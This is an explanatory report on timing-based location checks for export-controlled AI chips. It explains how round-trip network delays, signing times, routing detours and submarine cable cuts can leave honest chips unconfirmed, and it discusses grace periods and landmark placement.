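# False alarms and operational failures in timing-based location checks on AI chips

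## How does a timing check locate a chip, and what counts as failing it?

A timing check measures how long a computer chip takes to answer a message, which puts an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the message over the internet and times the reply. Researchers and US lawmakers have proposed such checks for AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Some writers call the method delay-based or ping-based location verification. It needs no satellite receiver and probably no new hardware, but it depends on ordinary networks, which are sometimes slow or broken, so a chip that has never left its licensed data centre can fail.

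The United States began restricting exports of its most advanced AI chips in 2022, chiefly to slow AI development and military uses of AI in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces these controls, can refuse a licence before a sale but has no reliable way to see where a chip goes afterwards. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites an estimate that smugglers brought 100,000 controlled chips into China in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to a million. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Inspectors visit data centres, but prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro staged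 rows of non-working replicas for them (Avellar and Grunewald, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026). These enforcement problems have led to interest in using the chip itself to provide evidence of diversion, the illegal movement of a chip to a place or user outside its licence. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a mechanism of this kind.

### From a reply to a distance

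Brass and Aarne set out the method in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Later papers rely on this proposal more than any other. For a chip licensed for a data centre in Kuala Lumpur and a landmark in Singapore, about 300 km away, one check runs as follows.

1. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, typically a random number that it has never used before, and starts its clock.
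2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its manufacturer stored inside it, and sends the signature back. This cryptographic proof of identity is called attestation. Nobody can prepare the signature in advance, because nobody knows the number in advance.
3. The landmark stops its clock when the reply arrives, and checks that the signature matches the chip on its list. The interval is the round-trip time, or RTT. Suppose it is 12 milliseconds (ms). The chip's own clock plays no part.
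4. The landmark converts the RTT into a distance bound, the farthest away that the chip can be. For 12 ms the bound is 1,200 km.
5. The landmark compares the circle of that radius with the permitted area. China lies well outside a 1,200 km circle around Singapore, so the chip is not in China.

The conversion in the fourth step rests on the speed of light in glass. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The RTT covers the journey out and the journey back, so half of it belongs to each direction:

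greatest distance in km = 200 × RTT in ms ÷ 2 = 100 × RTT in ms

Readers who go back to the sources should watch the factor of two. IAPS multiplies by 200 because its figures are one-way times.

"Permitted area" can mean either the country on a chip's licence or everywhere outside the restricted countries, and the difference matters for honest owners. The 1,200 km circle takes in Malaysia, but also Singapore and a good part of Indonesia, so the check has not shown that the chip is in the country on its licence. In some places it never could, because the border is too close. The Malaysian city of Johor Bahru is just over a kilometre from Singapore, and light in fibre crosses that gap in a few millionths of a second. IAPS therefore separates the general problem of finding a chip anywhere from the narrower one of showing that it is outside the restricted countries, and considers only the narrower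 one ready for use soon. For that purpose, a large circle can be good enough.

IAPS tried the narrow version on real network measurements, with an imagined landmark in Osaka. Traffic between data centres in Osaka and Tokyo took 4.665 ms one way on average, an RTT of 9.33 ms, so a chip in Tokyo would get a bound of 933 km. IAPS judged it implausible that such a chip was in China. Traffic between Osaka and Shanghai took 24.24 ms one way, which gives a bound of 4,848 km. A circle of that radius around Osaka covers all of Japan and most of China, so a smuggled chip in Shanghai would fail the check. But a chip in Tokyo whose RTT had risen to 48 ms would get nearly the same circle and would also fail.

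Using more landmarks helps, because the chip must lie inside every circle at once, but much depends on having one nearby. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) shows this with rented AI chips located by network timing, though without a manufacturer's key. For a machine that its provider listed in Sofia, the tightest circle from 30 reference points had a radius of 3,168 km. This ruled out nine of eleven false locations, including New York and Singapore, but not Reykjavik. For an Nvidia B200, the test used 169 measurement devices around the world, the nearest of which recorded 0.79 ms. That reading put the chip within 79 km of the device. The combined readings placed it within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all eleven false locations.

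Alpay and Alpay used the shortest RTT from each point, whereas IAPS used averages in its Osaka example. The shortest RTT is better for an honest owner because one fast reply is enough to prove where the chip was at that moment, even if a hundred others that afternoon were slow.

### A physical limit and a fitted curve

The chip's distance can be at most 100 km per millisecond of RTT. Messages wait in routers and follow indirect cable routes, and the RTT also includes the time the chip takes to produce its signature. Nearly every reply therefore arrives later than distance alone would require, which makes nearly every circle larger than necessary.

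A checker can shrink the circles by fitting a curve to past measurements. The landmarks time messages to one another, and since their positions are known, the results show how far traffic in the region usually gets in a given time. If it usually covers 60 km per millisecond of RTT, a 12 ms reply would put the chip within about 720 km, instead of the physical limit of 1,200 km. But a chip 900 km away on an unusually direct cable could also reply in 12 ms, and the curve would wrongly place it within 720 km. Curves fitted in one region also work poorly in others. IAPS found an average RTT of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai and about 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away.

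Radio and laser signals through air or space travel faster than light in glass, at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. A cautious checker might therefore allow 150 km per millisecond of RTT instead of 100, a limit no signal can exceed. The larger allowance also makes honest chips more likely to fail. At 150 km per millisecond, the 9.33 ms RTT between Osaka and Tokyo gives a bound of 1,400 km, and a circle of that radius around Osaka reaches China. After some experiments with real network times, IAPS expected this stricter rule to often fail chips that were in fact close to a landmark, perhaps in more than half of cases.

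Whichever speed the checker picks, a quick reply shows that the chip is near, but a slow one doesn't show where it is. Congestion, a detour or a deliberate pause can delay a reply, but nothing can make it arrive before light could have carried it. Alpay and Alpay call RTT "one-sided evidence" for this reason. With an RTT of 200 ms, the bound is 20,000 km, about the distance between opposite points on the globe, so the circle excludes no place on Earth. AI Frontiers suggests treating such a huge area as a warning sign, since a smuggler might be holding replies back. That is reasonable, but a damaged cable can also delay replies this much.

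### Three possible results

A check can therefore end in three ways. The chip is confirmed if the timing proves that it is in the permitted area. It is unconfirmed if the timing proves nothing, because the reply came too late or never came. It is contradicted if the timing shows that it is somewhere else.

A reply contradicts a chip's licensed location only if it arrives too quickly to have come from there. Suppose the chip licensed for Kuala Lumpur answers a landmark in Hong Kong in 2 ms. The chip must be within 200 km of Hong Kong, but Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 25 ms even over a perfectly straight fibre.

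Network problems cannot cause this result for an honest chip. If the chip is 2,500 km from a landmark, its RTT to that landmark is at least 25 ms, so the bound is at least 2,500 km. The same holds for any distance and any landmark, so the chip's true position is inside every circle that the checker draws. Slow links only make the circles larger. If the chip is where it should be, network problems can therefore lead only to "unconfirmed".

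A false "contradicted" result requires a mistake on the checker's side, such as a fitted curve that is too tight or a landmark with the wrong position on file. Alpay and Alpay found a likely case of the latter when one of their 169 devices recorded an RTT of under a millisecond, although its registered position was far from the chip. If they had trusted that position, they would have located the chip near it. The other 168 devices agreed with one another, so they discarded the reading and attributed it to an error in the registered position. An agency that ran its own landmarks could verify their positions and should have a lower error rate than one in 169, but a scheme with only one landmark in a region would have no others there to reveal a bad record.

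The two kinds of failure thus deserve very different treatment, which the proposals do not always give them. IAPS classes chips as suspicious if they have stopped reporting or their location cannot be estimated, and it would let regulators act whenever they cannot confidently place a chip in a permitted location. It does concede that changes in a data centre's connections may cause a jump in a chip's usual reply time. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a chip in a shipping crate or a warehouse cannot answer at all, because the method works only once someone has installed and connected the chip. If the agency treats each such failure to reply as possible diversion, it will raise false alarms about chips that are where they should be. The usual remedy is a grace period, a set time for which a chip may stay unconfirmed before it triggers an alarm.

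### How much delay a check can absorb

How easily an honest chip goes from confirmed to unconfirmed depends mostly on geography. The delay margin is the extra RTT the chip can have before the check can no longer rule out a forbidden country. It equals the distance from the landmark to the nearest point of that country, divided by 100 km per millisecond, minus the chip's ordinary RTT.

For a landmark in Singapore, the nearest part of China where anyone might plausibly run a data centre is the south coast of Hainan, an island province roughly 2,000 km away. Any reply in under about 20 ms therefore rules China out. A chip in Singapore might ordinarily reply in 1 ms, so it could take almost twenty times as long and still pass the check. The chip in Kuala Lumpur has a slightly smaller margin, at most 17 ms, because light needs 3 ms for the round trip to Singapore.

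A landmark in Taipei must receive a reply in under 2 ms to rule out the island of Pingtan, which is just off the coast of Fujian and less than 200 km away. That limit also has to cover delays in the local network and the time the chip takes to sign the challenge. If its security processor needed 2 ms to sign, every check would fail even if the network worked perfectly. A chip in Kaohsiung, in southern Taiwan, would need a closer landmark because it is about 300 km from Taipei and could never answer in less than 3 ms.

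The Osaka example has a margin of only about 0.2 ms. The bound for a chip in Tokyo was 933 km, and the nearest corner of China, where it meets Russia and North Korea, is about 950 km from Osaka. A slightly busier link would use up that margin. A landmark in Tokyo would raise the margin to around 10 ms, because the chip's ordinary RTT would be close to zero and China would be a little farther away.

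A looser time limit cannot make up for a missing landmark. If the agency accepted replies of 5 ms in Taipei, it would also accept replies from chips up to 500 km away, including those along a long stretch of the Chinese coast. IAPS therefore wanted a landmark for each major city or subregion in East Asia and eastern Europe, but only several each for North America, Africa and Australia, which are far from any restricted country. It thought several dozen would be enough for the world, at a total cost below $1 million over several years. Avellar and Grunewald later gave a higher estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark network, plus under $1 million for firmware development. The upper figure matches 500 servers at $25,000 each, the top of the range that Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes to IAPS. Even that is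 small compared with the chip makers' profits, so cost alone is a weak reason to accept thin timing margins.

### Where the technology stands

A rudimentary timing check has run on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. According to Transformer, the demonstration used Google cloud servers as landmarks, which suggests that a scheme could rent much of the infrastructure it needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates software-only checks as feasible in the near term and tamper-resistant hardware versions as still requiring research.

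In December 2025 Nvidia announced its own optional monitoring software and stressed that its chips contained no tracking hardware and no kill switch. TechInformed, relaying a Reuters report, described an agent that would estimate a chip's location from the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, starting with the newer Blackwell generation. The software became generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. It checks the integrity of each chip daily or on demand, but Nvidia supports attestation only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin, and not on the H100, on which the prototype ran.

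On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make Fleet Intelligence, previously optional, mandatory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. The same month BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

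EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence estimates location from communication delay and other technical measurements. Nvidia did not explain in its own announcements how it converts a delay into a location. The Reuters comparison was with ordinary internet geolocation services, which suggests that the result is more likely a fitted estimate than a strict physical bound. If so, the check could contradict the location an honest neocloud in Johor reports for its chips, as well as fail to confirm it.

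## Why might an honest chip look too far away on an ordinary day?

A landmark counts every millisecond between its challenge and the reply as 100 km of possible distance, but much of that time has nothing to do with how far away the chip is. Some of it passes inside the data centre, while the chip signs its answer and other machines pass it along. More passes on the internet, where messages queue behind other traffic and often take long routes for commercial reasons. These delays occur even when there is no fault or damaged cable. For the owner of an honest chip, how long a delay lasts matters as much as its size, because a landmark can wait for a busy hour to pass but not for a route that stays long for weeks.

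### Inside the data centre

Most AI chips cannot communicate over the internet on their own. The server's ordinary processor, the CPU, talks to the landmark and relays the messages that the chip has signed, according to a later IAPS outline of how to build the scheme. Each reply passes through the server's operating system, drivers and network card. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a design for locating chips by mobile radio, notes that each of these adds jitter, meaning delay that varies from one reply to the next. A CPU busy feeding data to a training run may also take longer to start handling the challenge.

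The time a chip takes to sign can be negligible or very long, depending on what the landmark asks it to sign. Published timings come from other uses of attestation. *TPM-Attest* (2026) proposes hardware checks against cheating in computer games. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) protects AI models on rented servers and reports timings for a machine with an Nvidia H200 chip. *ExclaveFL* (2024) covers several organisations training a model together, and *Laminator* (2024) covers hardware proofs about what a model did. The table gives their results as distances, along with an estimate by Rajaraman and colleagues for a chip that only encrypts a short reply.

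| What the machine does | Time taken | Distance it adds to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Security module in Intel firmware signs a report on the machine's state (*TPM-Attest*) | 2.10 s | 210,000 km |
| Server with an H200 completes a full attestation (Schambach and colleagues) | 1.16 s | 116,000 km |
| Processor attests to a model's input and output (*Laminator*) | 29 to 127 ms | 2,900 to 12,700 km |
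| AMD security processor returns a signed report (*ExclaveFL*) | under 7 ms | under 700 km |
| Software version of a security module signs a report (*ExclaveFL*) | 4 ms | 400 km |
| Encryption engine on the chip seals a short reply (Rajaraman and colleagues) | about 0.01 ms | 1 km |

Each millisecond a chip spends signing adds 100 km to the distance bound. The landmark measures only the total time, so the delay looks the same as an extra 100 km of fibre in each direction. A chip that needed 29 ms to sign would exceed the 20 ms limit for a landmark in Singapore even if it were right next to the landmark.

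The remedy is to do the slow work before timing starts. A chip can go through a full attestation once, use it to certify a new key, and then sign the timed challenges with only that key. In *Laminator*'s tests, signing with such a key added at most 1.2% to the computing time, while a full attestation each time added between 39% and 3,955%. IAPS outlines the same order, in which the chip and the landmark authenticate each other and open an encrypted connection before the landmark starts timing.

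The checker could instead subtract the signing time from the RTT, but it would have to subtract the shortest time that any chip of that model could need. If it subtracted the average, a chip that signed faster than average would get a circle that was too small and might leave out the chip's true position. The subtraction itself could then cause a contradicted result for an honest chip. Subtracting a fixed amount would also remove only part of the delay, because the full attestation that Schambach and colleagues timed varied from run to run, with a standard deviation of 31 ms, which corresponds to 3,100 km.

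### Firewalls, proxies and changed addresses

Some challenges never reach the chip. Company firewalls usually block unsolicited messages from outside, including pings. Alpay and Alpay rented a chip on a machine that did not answer ordinary pings, so they timed an open port on it instead. Under the IAPS proposal, the chip would make the first connection, which avoids part of the difficulty, but owners must still configure their networks to allow the exchange. Firewalls can block outgoing messages too. In its *Confidential compute attestation guide*, a company that rents out AI chips tells customers to check that their firewall permits traffic to two Nvidia servers needed for attestation. If someone replaces the firewall and forgets one such rule, every chip behind it may become unconfirmed at about the same time.

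Landmarks may also fail to reach an honest chip at its internet address. Under the IAPS outline, the first landmark passes the address to other landmarks near the chip's claimed location, and each opens its own connection. Many sites put thousands of machines behind one public address, and their firewalls may admit only the landmark the chip contacted first. A site with two internet providers may also switch from one to the other, which usually changes its public address. In either case, the other landmarks would get no answer to their challenges, although the chip is running and online.

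A proxy is a gateway through which a company sends its traffic, often so that security software can inspect it, and it may be in a different country from the chip. Suppose a firm with a data centre in Johor sends all its traffic through a proxy in Hong Kong. A challenge from a landmark in Singapore, a few dozen kilometres from the chip, would travel more than 5,000 km to reach it, and so would the reply on its way back. The RTT would exceed 50 ms.

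A landmark in Hong Kong could produce a worse error. If it timed plain pings and the gateway answered them in 2 ms, the landmark would place the chip within 200 km of Hong Kong. The result would be "contradicted" even though the chip had never left Johor. This error comes from a badly designed check that times an answer from another machine, and slow networks cannot cause it for an honest chip. IAPS describes each landmark opening a secure connection and then sending a series of pings, so the system's builder must make sure the chip itself signs every answer the check uses.

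### Queues and lost messages

Once a reply leaves the site, it shares cables and routers with other traffic. When messages reach a router faster than the outgoing link can carry them, they wait in the router's memory for anything from a fraction of a millisecond to a hundred milliseconds or more. Most queues clear in seconds, but a link without enough capacity for its evening traffic may stay full for hours every day.

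When a router's memory is full, it drops messages, and the sender has to send them again. By default, Linux, the operating system on most servers, waits at least 200 ms before resending an unacknowledged message. If the measured time includes that wait, the distance bound no longer excludes any place on Earth. A landmark can avoid this by recording a lost challenge as a missing reading and sending a new challenge with a new random number.

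Queues may be a modest problem on a typical day. *Day in the Life of RIPE Atlas* (2025) examined data from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices that volunteers host. One user had set up hourly pings from 50 countries to four TikTok servers. On 21 February 2024, the average RTTs from Japan, Germany, the United States, South Africa and Brazil stayed stable throughout the day. This was a single day, and a bad hour at one site may not show up in a national average, but the result suggests that the usual delay on a path comes mainly from the path itself rather than from queues.

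The standard defence against queues is to send several pings and keep only the fastest reply. IAPS suggests 20 pings in sequence. If each ping independently had a 50% chance of being delayed by a queue, all 20 would be slow only about once in a million attempts. With a 95% chance, all 20 would be slow 36% of the time.

Pings sent in quick succession do not have independent chances of avoiding congestion. On an overloaded evening link, twenty pings sent within two seconds join the same queue, so they are little more useful than one. If they were spread over different hours, at least one would probably cross the link while it was quiet. IAPS recommends comparing measurements over hours or days for much the same reason.

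Using the fastest reply cannot remove a delay that every reply shares. In simulations by Rajaraman and colleagues, replies over an ordinary 5G mobile connection took between 27 and 57 ms, even with no other traffic in the cell. Data centres use fibre, but a small site might fall back on a mobile link when its fibre fails. The fastest of 20 replies would then take close to 27 ms, which means the chip could be up to 2,700 km away, and a landmark in Singapore could no longer rule out China.

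### How the internet picks a route

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately owned networks. Their routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which addresses they can deliver to. When a router has several routes to the same destination, it follows preferences that its operator has set. Operators usually prefer to send traffic through a network that pays them, then through one that swaps traffic with them for free, and finally through one that charges them. Among equally preferred routes, routers generally take the one that crosses the fewest networks.

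These basic rules don't take distance or delay into account, so traffic can take a path through two networks that goes via Tokyo instead of a path through three networks that stays in Singapore. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to a server in New York that goes through St Petersburg, Stockholm and Munich, back to Stockholm, and then through Helsinki. The message travels 11,050 km, while the direct distance is about 7,500 km.

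Even a connection that looks local may cover a long distance. Networks often meet at an internet exchange point, where many of them link their equipment and swap traffic directly. In remote peering, a network joins an exchange in a city where it has no equipment by renting a long-distance link to the exchange. Other networks there hand over traffic as if the remote network were local, and the traffic then travels to wherever that network really is. The Internet Society's *When “Nearby” Isn’t Nearby* reports many cases, especially with remote peering, in which traffic covered two, four or more times the direct distance. It attributes these detours to operators' everyday routing decisions, not to measurement errors.

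Whether a detour of that size matters depends on the landmark. Replies from Kuala Lumpur to Singapore could take a path six times as long as the direct one and still arrive within 20 ms. In the previous section's Osaka example, however, the measured RTT from Tokyo is already 2.3 times the minimum for the distance, and the remaining margin would cover only 20 km of extra fibre in each direction.

The route back also often differs from the route out. *Day in the Life of RIPE Atlas* compared almost 28 million traces between 770 fixed measuring stations, where a trace is a list of the routers along a path. Only 21% of the traces had the same number of steps in both directions, as any symmetric route must. About half crossed the same number of networks. The distance bound remains valid, because each direction must cover at least the straight-line distance. But an owner who traces the path from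 the data centre to the landmark sees only the route out, and may miss a detour on the route back.

The route to a data centre can change overnight even if nothing changes at the site. An operator along the path may let a contract lapse, reroute traffic to save money or close a link for maintenance. Routers then switch to the next best route, usually within minutes, and nobody has to tell the data centre. Mistakes can also change routes. Lone's *The Internet Landscape in the Middle East*, written in late 2024, describes how Pakistan Telecom accidentally claimed YouTube's addresses in 2008 and caused a worldwide outage. In the data Lone analysed, Iraq had the most routing incidents in the region, followed by Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

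Networks now protect themselves with signed records of who may announce which addresses, and Lone reports that these records cover almost all addresses in the Emirates. The records help contain mistakes like Pakistan Telecom's, but they offer no protection against a legitimate route that is long, because the network announcing it is authorized to do so.

### Traffic that leaves the country and returns

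Two networks in the same city can exchange traffic there only if both connect there. Otherwise their traffic goes to a place where they do connect, possibly on another continent, and comes back, which engineers call tromboning. IAPS expects it mainly in regions with less developed infrastructure, and the distribution of exchange points gives some support to that. According to *Five Blind Men and the Internet* (2025), Africa has 6.7% of the world's exchange points and the Middle East has 2.2%. About half of all countries have just one, and 50 have none.

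The Gulf has a long record of such detours. RIPE NCC (2020), the organisation that allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, found traffic in the region crossing distant locations when it could have used local exchange points. The SAMENA Council, a telecoms industry body, reports that Gulf providers favoured exchanges in Amsterdam and Frankfurt. In an old presentation, the exchange operator UAE-IX put the expected RTT between two points in Dubai at 1 to 2 ms. Frankfurt is about 4,800 km away, so if both the request and the reply went through it, the RTT would be at least 96 ms. China begins roughly 2,300 km from Dubai, so a landmark in Dubai would need a reply within about 23 ms to rule out China.

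Connections within the region have improved since then. Before the 2010s, most traffic had to pass through Europe or Asia. RIPE NCC's *The Role of Internet Exchange Points (IXPs) in the Middle East* (2024) now counts around 15 working exchanges in nearly 10 countries. Lone also found stronger links between neighbouring countries in the Middle East than in Central Asia. A Gulf data centre built for AI probably has better connections than an average office in the region, but its owner would still need to check how traffic reaches each landmark.

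The clearest numbers come from Central Asia. *Day in the Life of RIPE Atlas* used monthly traces, begun in January 2024, among hosts in five countries. Russia was on the path of 42.4% of the traces from Kazakhstan, 72.6% of those from Tajikistan and 80.7% of those from Iran. The landmark measures only time, so passing through a restricted country does not in itself count against a chip, but the extra distance does because it delays the reply.

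Tromboning also occurs in places with excellent infrastructure. In January 2026, the network operator Landy Bible asked for help on an engineers' mailing list, in a thread called *Optimizing Singapore peering?*. Bible's network offered one service from several cities, and internet routing decided which city each user reached. The network was connected to an exchange in Singapore, but a large share of the traffic that began in Singapore was arriving in Tokyo. Traffic from Google's cloud was the worst affected, with response times of nearly a second in tests, compared with a normal worldwide figure of under 100 ms.

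The detour cannot explain that whole second, because light in fibre needs only about 53 ms for the round trip between Singapore and Tokyo. Intergalactic Auditor (2026), a pseudonymous poster in the same thread, suspected that relays or inspection servers in Japan were handling the traffic, but nobody in the thread proved this.

The case matters for timing checks because the demonstration on Nvidia's H100 used Google cloud servers as landmarks. A rented server in Singapore may be close to a chip on the map but thousands of kilometres away by cable. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could ask exporters or chip users to start a check with the nearest landmark. If software chose that landmark the way Bible's network served its users, a chip in Singapore might end up answering a landmark in Tokyo. IAPS therefore advises placing landmarks in data centres that connect directly to the chip users'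 internet providers, and avoiding those that depend on a cloud company's private network.

### A rerouted site in Johor

Suppose the chips in a Johor data centre normally answer a landmark in Singapore in 2 ms. Any reply in under about 20 ms rules out China, so the delay margin is 18 ms. The site's internet provider then loses its direct connection to the landmark's network, and traffic between them starts passing through another city. For every 100 km between Singapore and that city, the detour adds 1 ms to each direction that takes it, because the message has to travel there and back. The table adds this delay to the normal 2 ms and assumes perfectly straight cables, so real figures would be higher.

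| Traffic passes through | Distance from Singapore | RTT if one direction detours | RTT if both directions detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 5 ms | 8 ms |
| Jakarta | 900 km | 11 ms | 20 ms |
| Bangkok | 1,400 km | 16 ms | 30 ms |
| Hong Kong | 2,600 km | 28 ms | 54 ms |
| Tokyo | 5,300 km | 55 ms | 108 ms |

A chip still passes the check if its traffic takes a detour inside Malaysia. A detour through Jakarta passes if only one direction changes, but if both do, even a slightly indirect cable would push the delay over the limit. Detours through Hong Kong or Tokyo fail whether one direction changes or both. With both directions passing through Tokyo, the delay grows by 106 ms, almost six times the margin, and the distance bound rises from 200 km to 10,800 km, a radius that covers all of China. The chip is still in Johor, and its users may not notice the delay, because a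 tenth of a second makes little difference to a training run that stays inside one building.

Taking the fastest of 20 pings would not help, since all 20 would go through Tokyo and even the fastest would take 108 ms. Repeating the measurement every day for a week would not help either. IAPS wants the system to flag a chip only when suspicious readings form a consistent pattern over hours or days. That rule works well against delays from queues, but a lasting detour produces such a pattern. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that regulators could assume the worst whenever the measurements cannot exclude a restricted country. At the Johor site, this would cast suspicion on a company because of a contract between two other companies. The same paper lists reducing false positives as an open research question.

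Investigators could find out what had caused the delay. If the site's provider had changed its route, ordinary machines on the same network in Johor would have slowed down by about the same amount at the same time. A trace from each end would probably show the routers in Tokyo, and IAPS also proposes asking internet providers directly. Such evidence would explain the delay, but the chip's location would stay unconfirmed until a fast reply arrived.

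A second landmark on a different network could supply that reply. Kuala Lumpur is about 1,900 km from Hainan, so a reply to a landmark there in under roughly 19 ms would rule out China. If the Johor site's provider carried the traffic within Malaysia, the chip would answer in perhaps 5 ms, whatever had happened to the route to Singapore. Even at $25,000 a year, the top of the cost range in the previous section, the extra server would cost little compared with investigating a data centre full of chips that had never moved. It would fail to help only if both landmarks depended on the same distant connection, so whoever places them needs to check network contracts as well as locations.

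## What do cable cuts and internet shutdowns do to the checks?

The Johor site in the previous section lost its quick route because of one contract. A broken submarine cable can do the same to every data centre in a region at once, and the repair may take months. Submarine cables carry over 99% of the data that travels between continents, according to the *Report of the Working Groups* (2026) from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. When a cable fails, its traffic has to move to other cables or to lines over land, which are often longer and may already be busy. A government-ordered internet shutdown has a harsher effect, because replies may not arrive at all.

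### What happens to traffic after a break

Many telecoms companies buy their connections to the rest of the world from a handful of international carriers. After several cables broke in the Red Sea, Doug Madory, who analyses internet traffic at the monitoring company Kentik, explained on its podcast (Kentik, 2025) that when a cable fails, several companies lose the same carrier at once. Their routers automatically shift traffic to the remaining carriers through BGP, which considers neither spare capacity nor distance. People arrange further changes by phone. Within a few hours of the Red Sea cuts, du, one of the two main providers in the United Arab Emirates, had begun using an extra carrier with a route overland through Iraq to Turkey.

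Some of these changes are hard to see from a data centre. After two cables in the Baltic Sea broke in November 2024, Stergiopoulos (2025), in *How the Internet Routed Around Cable Damage in the Baltic Sea*, sorted 2,141 paths between Germany and Finland by how their traffic had moved. Traffic went through different networks on 637 paths, and through different routers in the same networks on 1,044. On the other 460, the routers stayed the same and only the fibre between them changed. A site owner on one of those 460 paths would find the same list of routers in traces from before and after the break, so an unchanged list doesn't prove that the traffic still takes its usual cable.

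A cable cut affects a site more when the break is nearby and little spare capacity remains. Mike Hicks of the monitoring company ThousandEyes reports both effects in *Diving Into the Red Sea Cable Cuts & More Outage News*. Traffic between Amazon's cloud and Europe took 100 to 200 ms longer but lost almost no messages. Routes through Jeddah, close to the damage, became slower and also lost messages. So did some traffic leaving Riyadh, which usually crosses Saudi Arabia to reach the cables at Jeddah.

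Places with few backup routes can lose their connection. Late in 2025, Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, observed that a fault on the West Africa Cable System cut traffic on Cameroon's main networks by 90% to 99% at times. The networks recovered the same evening. Tonga had a longer outage in January 2022, when a volcanic eruption severed its only submarine cable and left the country almost entirely offline for weeks.

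### How often cables break and how long repairs take

Submarine cables break routinely. ITU's *Submarine cable resilence* reports over 170 repairs in 2025. *Navigating Hostile Waters* (Mauldin, 2026), an analysis for the research firm TeleGeography, reports about 200 faults in a typical year, most of them caused by anchors and fishing. Deep water protects cables from both, but the Red Sea is fairly shallow, and ships anchor there while they wait to enter the Suez Canal.

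A repair follows a fixed order, and ITU gives the usual time for each step.

| Step | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Locate the fault with tests from the shore | 1 to 3 days |
| Find a ship, load spare cable and obtain permits | 3 to 5 days, or longer if permits are slow |
| Sail to the fault | 2 to 5 days, or over 10 in remote areas |
| Find and lift the cable | Hours, or several days in difficult conditions |
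| Join the ends | 1 to 3 days, in calm weather |
| Lower the cable and bury it | 1 to 2 days |
| Test it | Under a day |

The repair steps take one to three weeks if nothing goes wrong, but a lot often goes wrong before the ship arrives. The average time before a repair begins rose from under 20 days in 2012 to over 50 days in 2024, even though the number of repairs per year and the number of repair ships stayed stable.

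Repair times vary widely around that average. Sofia Connect's *ITU's submarine cable resilience report puts numbers on a problem* (2026) gives other figures from the same ITU report, covering 3,053 repairs in 140 countries. Half of the repairs began within 8 days, but the mean was 22.7 days, so a minority that began very late must pull the mean up. South Africa had the fastest start, at 1.95 days. Africa's only permanent, dedicated repair ship is stationed at Cape Town, and it needs more than 10 days to reach a fault off the north of the continent.

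The worst recent cases were in the Red Sea. In 2024 a ship that Houthi forces had disabled dragged its anchor across three cables, which took six months to repair. Four more cables broke in September 2025. Gulf News' *Red Sea cable chaos* (2025) reported an estimate of two to six weeks for the repairs. According to Mauldin, three of the cables took five months and the fourth was still out of service in March 2026. He blames the delays on attacks on shipping and restrictions on permits. A grace period based on the typical repair time, or even on the official estimate, would have expired long before the repairs were finished.

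A site may recover before the cable is repaired. Madory expected the extra delay on cloud networks to shrink as their operators found better replacement routes. The repair time is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast of how long a chip stays unconfirmed.

### How much delay engineers have measured

The most careful measurements come from the Baltic, where a cable between Sweden and Lithuania failed on 17 November 2024 and the C-Lion1 cable between Finland and Germany failed a day later. Aben's *Does the Internet Route Around Damage?* used RIPE Atlas devices, which ping one another every four minutes. For each path, it subtracted the fastest reply time in the hour before the cut from the fastest just after. A well-designed timing check also keeps only the fastest reply, so these increases convert directly into larger distance bounds.

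About 80% of the paths between Sweden and Lithuania and 70% of those between Finland and Germany were as fast as before, and neither cut caused a visible rise in lost messages. Viviers (2025), in *Analysing the Baltic Sea Cable Cuts with RIPE Atlas*, found much the same after a cable between Sweden and Latvia broke in January 2025.

West Africa had less backup capacity when an underwater landslide off Côte d'Ivoire damaged four cable systems at once on 14 March 2024. Slides by Aben (2025) show RTTs and message loss rising at the same time, which suggests that the surviving links were overloaded. TechAfrica News (2026) reports that the cuts slowed or crippled services in more than a dozen countries.

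| Break | Added RTT | Added to the distance bound | Lost messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Sea, September 2025, Amazon's cloud to Europe | 100 to 200 ms | 10,000 to 20,000 km | Almost none |
| West Africa, March 2024 | About 20 to 30 ms | 2,000 to 3,000 km | Increased |
| Sweden to Latvia, January 2025 | 5 to 20 ms | 500 to 2,000 km | No increase |
| Sweden to Lithuania, November 2024, worst tenth of paths | 10 to 20 ms | 1,000 to 2,000 km | No increase |
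| Finland to Germany, November 2024, worst fifth of paths | 5 ms or more | 500 km or more | No increase |

Aben's analysis of the Baltic cuts covers only the first 12 hours after each cut, so it doesn't show how long the slower paths stayed slow. Aben also warns that the devices may not represent whole countries, and that the results don't show what a further break would have done.

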